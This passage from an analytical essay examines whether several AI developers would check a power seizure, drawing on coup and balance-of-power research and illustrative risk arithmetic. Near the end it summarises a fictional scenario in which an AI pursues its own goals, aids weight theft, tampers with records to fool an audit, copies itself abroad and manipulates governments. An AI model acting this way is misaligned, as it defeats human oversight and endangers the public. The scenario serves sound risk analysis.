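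Two findings from international relations research seem especially relevant to AI. First, empires grow larger and more stable when their rulers find better ways to govern them and to turn what they conquer into more power. AI could help with both, because a regime could use it to govern an occupied country and could run it on captured data centres. Second, in modern Europe, powers from the edge of the system, notably Russia and the United States, repeatedly helped to restore the balance of power. If a regime were trying to dominate the whole world, there would be no outside powers left to do this.

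None of the states in these cases had nuclear weapons to deter a stronger rival. Modern Europe, where the theory does better, was also deliberately excluded. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that over the past five centuries, states often formed coalitions against a leading power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. When power at sea became more concentrated, states formed fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader and more and larger alliances with it.

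Levy and Thompson explain this by arguing that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking other great powers' territory. An American regime that sold AI abroad and left borders alone might look like a sea power to foreign governments. If Davidson is right that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone, those governments could end up allied with the regime until it was too strong to resist.

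Even European states were sometimes slow to react. *Balancing, Stability, and War* concludes that they didn't balance against Napoleonic France until 1813–1815, though it endangered the international system at least as much as the Soviet Union later did. They eventually defeated Napoleon, but a delay of several years would be much more dangerous if AI allowed a regime to consolidate in months.

### When a coup stays at home

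A regime that does not try to dominate other countries gives them even less reason to act. Its neighbours may dislike what it has done, but they would lose trade and possibly access to its AI if they resisted. After a gradual takeover like Venezuela's, foreign governments are also still dealing with the same leader, and they have no obvious moment to object.

Outsiders who want to reverse a coup have to act quickly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, success has often required decisive action and has depended on how much support and control the ousted leader still has. Once the new leaders consolidate power, foreign governments must choose between punishing them and staying on good terms with them.

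Foreign governments often choose to stay on good terms with whoever seizes power. After Egypt's military overthrew its president in 2013, President Obama avoided calling it a coup and American aid continued, according to *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*. When Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, seized extra powers in 2021, the United States cut military aid gradually and only by half. The Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* argues that this was too little to change the army's mind. It contrasts Tunisia with Brazil, where American pressure reportedly convinced the generals not to help Jair Bolsonaro stay in power in 2022.

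In all three cases, the United States was the outside power with the most influence. If the seizure happened there, no other country could put the same pressure on American generals, who don't depend on foreign military aid.

In *Even Generals Need Friends*, Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) studied how foreign reactions to a coup affect how long its leaders stay in office. They used a database of political events to measure the responses of people at home, foreign states and international organisations, and collected new data on coup leaders' time in office. They expected hostile reactions to shorten that time. They found that international responses greatly affected how long leaders lasted, especially when the responses came from strong actors. They also found tentative evidence that states' reactions mattered most during the Cold War and those of international organisations mattered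 most afterwards.

This is a good reason to think that foreign governments could help bring down a regime if they chose to. But causation may partly run the other way, because governments may be readier to condemn a coup leader who already looks likely to fall. The relationship may also be weaker for a leading AI power. Most coup leaders have governed fairly poor countries that needed foreign aid, loans or weapons. An American regime would itself be the strongest actor, and many of the governments judging it would be using American AI to run their ministries. China and the European Union would be the outsiders best able to hurt it, but each would probably prefer the other to act first.

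## Whether several holders lower the total danger

Any rival strong enough to resist a seizure of power might also attempt one. With five frontier developers, five chief executives could try instead of one. More rivals could therefore make the world more dangerous overall, even if each attempt were less likely to work.

Suppose there are n holders, and each has the same chance p of attempting a seizure over some period. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tries is

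1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each holder independently has a 2% chance of trying to seize power. The chance that at least one tries is then 2% with one holder and 9.6% with five. If a lone holder who tries has an 80% chance of becoming entrenched, because nobody else has comparable AI, the total danger is 2% × 80%, or 1.6%. Five holders are safer only if the chance that an attempt leads to entrenchment falls below 1.6 ÷ 9.6, or about 17%.

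| Holders | Chance of at least one attempt | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 27% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 17% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9% |

Rivals can achieve part of the reduction after the group takes power. If they cut its chance of taking the government and its chance of consolidating afterwards to 40% each, only 16% of attempts would end in entrenchment, which is just low enough for five holders to be safer than one.

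These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The result also depends heavily on assumptions the formula leaves out.

A lone holder may be more likely to attempt a seizure than any one of five holders. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that putting ultimate power in one organisation encourages fierce internal competition for it, which often favours ruthless people. If this raised a lone holder's chance of trying to 6%, five holders at 2% each would be safer as long as fewer than half of their attempts succeeded. But competition could also make each holder more likely to try, for fear that another would do it first. If each of the five had a 4% chance of trying and the lone holder still had 2%, five holders would be safer only if fewer than about 9% of their attempts succeeded.

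Holders also differ greatly in what they could do. Suppose 100,000 people had downloaded a strong open model and each had a 0.01% chance of attempting a seizure. There would be ten attempts on average, but the total danger would stay below 1.6% if each attempt had less than about a one-in-600 chance of success. People with a few chips and no troops would probably have a much lower chance than that.

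Failed attempts can be dangerous too. The political scientist Erica De Bruin notes in *6+1 Questions* (2021) that rulers who survive a coup often use it to justify repression. After the failed 2016 coup in Turkey, President Erdoğan purged the army and public service, arrested opponents and shut down media organisations. A government that stopped a chief executive's plot might take over every AI developer. If one failed attempt in ten led to a dictatorship run by whoever defeated the attempt, the break-even figure for five holders would drop from 17% to about 8%.

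### Rulers who set their forces against one another

Many rulers have deliberately divided their armed forces into competing organisations, such as a regular army, a presidential guard and a militarised police force. Political scientists call this *counterbalancing*. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin explains that the forces outside the regular army report to the regime separately from the military chain of command and have access to the places that plotters would need to seize.

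In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) tested whether this works by combining data on many countries' security forces with sixteen case studies. The dataset behind De Bruin's later book covers 110 countries over fifty years and draws on more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources. It includes rulers who lost power as well as those who survived, whereas many earlier studies looked mainly at survivors.

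Coups against rulers who counterbalance are less likely to succeed. One possible reason is that plotters find it harder to organise across several forces, whose leaders rarely meet. But the case studies of twelve failed coups and four successful ones suggest that resistance from the other forces matters more. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, members of those forces have a reason to fight a new regime because they expect it to see them as a threat and perhaps disband them.

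Some forces also make it harder for coup plotters to capture the leader. Matthews studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that plotters were significantly more likely to succeed if they captured the leader. They were much less likely to capture a leader who had a presidential guard independent of the regular army.

But counterbalancing doesn't seem to reduce the number of coup attempts. De Bruin found that creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year, probably because it angered the existing army. New popular militias and intelligence services had this effect, but presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. As The Strategy Bridge points out, De Bruin can't rule out that leaders create new forces because they already face a high risk of a coup.

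Counterbalancing also makes a coup more likely to turn into a civil war, because there is another armed force to fight. De Bruin contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with its coup of 1965, which escalated into civil war. Jonathan Powell wrote a doctoral dissertation on coup-proofing, the broader set of methods rulers use to protect themselves from coups. He found that authoritarian leaders were more likely to face an insurgency when they had done a lot of coup-proofing and the risk of a coup was high.

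Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, argued that dividing the armed forces reduces the danger of a coup only until there are about two equally strong organisations, after which the danger may rise again. Their data for 1975 to 1999 supported this pattern for the number of coup attempts but not for their success, which is almost the reverse of De Bruin's result.

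In *Coup-proofing*, Jin attributes such inconsistencies partly to which kinds of forces researchers count and which data they use. Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg, reviewing De Bruin's book, called it the most comprehensive account so far but wanted to know how the results on coup success would change under other measures of counterbalancing.

If De Bruin is right, armed rivals make an attempt less likely to succeed but don't make attempts rarer. They may not lower the success rate enough to reduce the total danger. In the example above, five holders reduce it only if fewer than 17% of attempts succeed, and nearly half of all coup attempts have succeeded, including some against rulers who did counterbalance.

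### How far this applies to AI

The main reason counterbalancing works probably also applies to AI developers. A group that seized power would struggle to convince competing developers that it would leave them alone, just as plotters struggle to reassure a presidential guard. In the three-rival game, bystanders who expected the regime to turn on them needed much less confidence in one another to resist.

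But a presidential guard has weapons and is usually close to the palace, while a developer has neither advantage. A closer equivalent would be an army whose units got their AI from different suppliers, so that no single supplier could control them all through loyalties hidden in its AI.

Counterweights also usually answer to the head of state. They may stop a general from overthrowing a president, but they're much less useful when the president is seizing power. De Bruin's book covers traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. It doesn't cover self-coups like the one in Tunisia, which the Belfer Center treats as a distinct form of democratic breakdown. American AI developers would have a similar weakness as a check on a president, who can give orders to all of them.

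The increase in coup attempts after a ruler creates a new force may not carry over to AI. Soldiers resent losing money and status to a rival that their own government set up, but AI developers mostly face competitors that no government created. A government that took chips from the leading developer to build up a second one might provoke more resentment.

The danger of a longer fight probably applies to rival holders of AI too. Two sides with similar AI and access to troops could each believe they had a good chance of winning. If one side were a foreign government, the result could be a war between states instead of a civil war.

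### One Western project or several

A government could merge its domestic holders into one, and some plans for governing AI involve this. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that centralising is probably bad on balance because it would concentrate power, and that no one should be very confident it would be good.

A single project would make secret loyalties harder for outsiders to detect. It would also have no competitor forcing it to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would fall further behind. It would probably become more closely tied to the government too, because a president has limited time to deal with AI companies and could give much more of it to one project than to each of five. Merging the companies would remove several chief executives who might attempt a seizure, but the one who remained might have the president's help.

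A well-designed central project could reduce some of these dangers, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access. Forethought doubts this would be as reliable as real competitors, which have to sell good products to survive. A central project would allow this only because of a policy, which it might ignore once it became powerful enough.

The case for centralising is that several projects race one another and may neglect safety. One project might also find it easier to protect its models from theft, since it would have more money and fewer systems to defend. Forethought answers that the government could regulate several companies and require strong security from all of them. Companies sometimes compete on safety too, such as by examining one another's systems. If the United States centralised, China might do the same and try harder to steal the American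 model.

The researcher Aaron Scher thinks this leaves out an important argument. Each project that builds AGI might produce misaligned AI, which doesn't pursue the goals its developers intended, so having more projects makes it more likely that at least one will. Scher believes one misaligned AI would do more harm than an aligned one could prevent, because people are easier to kill or threaten than to protect.

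The arithmetic is the same as for seizures. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned AI, the chance that at least one of five projects does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If every such AI took over, the danger would be nearly 18 percentage points higher with five projects than with one. The danger of a human seizure from a lone holder was only 1.6%, so rivals couldn't offset this increase even if they prevented every seizure.

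But the draws may not be independent. Developers use similar training methods and learn from one another, so a method that fails at one company may well fail at the others. If all five succeeded or failed together, the danger would stay at 5%. However, similarity also makes rivals less able to resist a seizure, because an attacker who finds a weakness they all share can neutralise all of them.

Having more developers also means more attempts at making AI safe. A developer that succeeded could share its method or use its AI to examine everyone else's. Scher estimates a 75% or so chance that a shared solution to alignment would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe, but doubts that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors. If one holder's AI were misaligned, the others might also be able to contain it, whereas a sole project would have no rivals to do so. *AI centralization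 and the One Ring* argues that having several projects could remove quite a lot of the worry about a single dominant one.

Having several projects might also raise the risk of theft. Scher imagines hackers with a 50% chance of stealing a central project's model. If there were three projects, the hackers might put less effort into each and have only a 33% chance against each one, but they would still have about a 70% chance (1 − 0.67³) of getting at least one model. These numbers are again made up, but they show how the total danger can rise even when each attack is less likely to succeed. Theft could also help in resisting a seizure, because a government that had stolen an American model would be a stronger rival to an American regime. A criminal group with the same model, however, might do a lot of harm.

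Much of the disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the danger from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, and acknowledges that it hasn't modelled how this compares with the danger from concentrated power. Someone who thought loss of control much more likely could accept all its arguments about coups and still prefer a single project, though not every version of one. Scher, for example, wants fewer and more tightly controlled projects, and with Barnett rejected a US national project that would race for worldwide control.

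Some of Forethought's proposals fall between the two:

- A central project trains models and tests their safety, but several private companies adapt them and sell access.
- Several projects stay independent but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.
- The leading developer has to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

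The last proposal would help rivals most after a seizure, because they would already have the weights. Those models would be about a year behind the best one if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and about four months behind if it grew 1,000-fold.

### Three companies a month apart

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which several fictional American companies stay close together. At the start of 2027, OpenBrain is one month ahead of two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is more than six months behind until Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models.

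Competition pushes all three American companies to release powerful models quickly. A NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from a hospital network's medication software, and four patients die. The public is furious, and the government puts more officials inside the companies. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain devotes only 3%. OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, has developed its own goals and secretly helps China steal its weights.

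In October, someone leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 is misaligned. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge, and the president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model Elara-3 to audit each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and draws attention to everything suspicious about Elara-3, so the human experts get ambiguous results. The government decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

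The audit works better in the new story than in Kastner's scenario, where OpenBrain's model completely fools its competitors' weaker AI. The companies are closer in capability, so the auditor is more capable, and the government has the memo as well as the audit. The government also has a good alternative to the model it shuts down. With only one company, it would have had to choose between keeping a suspect model and falling far behind China.

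But power doesn't stay divided among the three companies for long. Two of them merge voluntarily. When China pulls ahead, the president makes OpenBrain sell most of its compute to the merged company, which leaves the country with one main project.

Agent-4 copies itself to other computers around the world before DeepCent shuts it down. It then publishes its weights and offers its help to dozens of governments, telling them that the United States wants to dominate everyone. More than a dozen countries accept, even though Washington threatens them with trade restrictions and offers other countries a share of 15% of its AI compute. These governments think they are acquiring their own frontier AI, but they don't control it, and Agent-4 is gaining influence over their weapons.

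The story's author expects a close race to produce a wider variety of AI, which makes it more likely both that at least one company builds an aligned model and that at least one builds a misaligned model. The author is unsure which effect would matter more. A close race also leads companies to release models sooner, so the public and the government learn earlier what AI can do.

This is one carefully worked-out story, and we can't infer from it how often a three-way race would end this way. Its author is more optimistic about alignment than most of the project's team, and the plot depends on Elara-3's honesty. Kokotajlo, who helped choose the events, thinks they feel "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but says similar things happen quite often in the team's simulation exercises.

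### Rivals who divide the world

At the end of the story, Agent-4 and the Chinese model threaten an all-out attack, and Elara-3 agrees to split the universe beyond Earth with them. The Chinese model gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The White House knows about the agreement, but the public hears only about an arms control treaty.

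Human rivals could make a similar bargain after a seizure, as Kastner's chief executive does with China. Suppose a regime would beat its rival 60% of the time, but the fight would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. On average, fighting would give the regime 48% of the original total (0.6 × 0.8) and the rival 32%. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives the regime between 48% and 68%.

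Restoring the old government might be worth less to the rival than either option. A developer that had been one of five competing companies, subject to courts and elections, might prefer a third of the new regime's power to its old position. A rival that fought the regime and won might also keep what it had captured. De Bruin's findings show why some forces resist a coup, but soldiers who resist to protect their own organisation may not be trying to protect democracy.

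A bargain between rivals is difficult because each side has to trust the other to keep it. The same problem makes a presidential guard fight plotters, and it's worse if one side expects to become much stronger. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 and the Chinese model can cooperate at first because neither could seize power alone. Their later deal with Elara-3 needs more protection, so the three models design a new AI to enforce it. Governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute while factories spend nearly a year making chips that can run only that AI. The deal could collapse at any time before the chips are ready.

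Rivals without such an enforcer might have to settle for a less stable division, with each side keeping enough weapons and AI to punish the other for cheating. Neither would control the world, and each would still face an external threat. But they might agree not to help each other's opponents, so people under either regime could lose the outside support that competing rivals would have given them.
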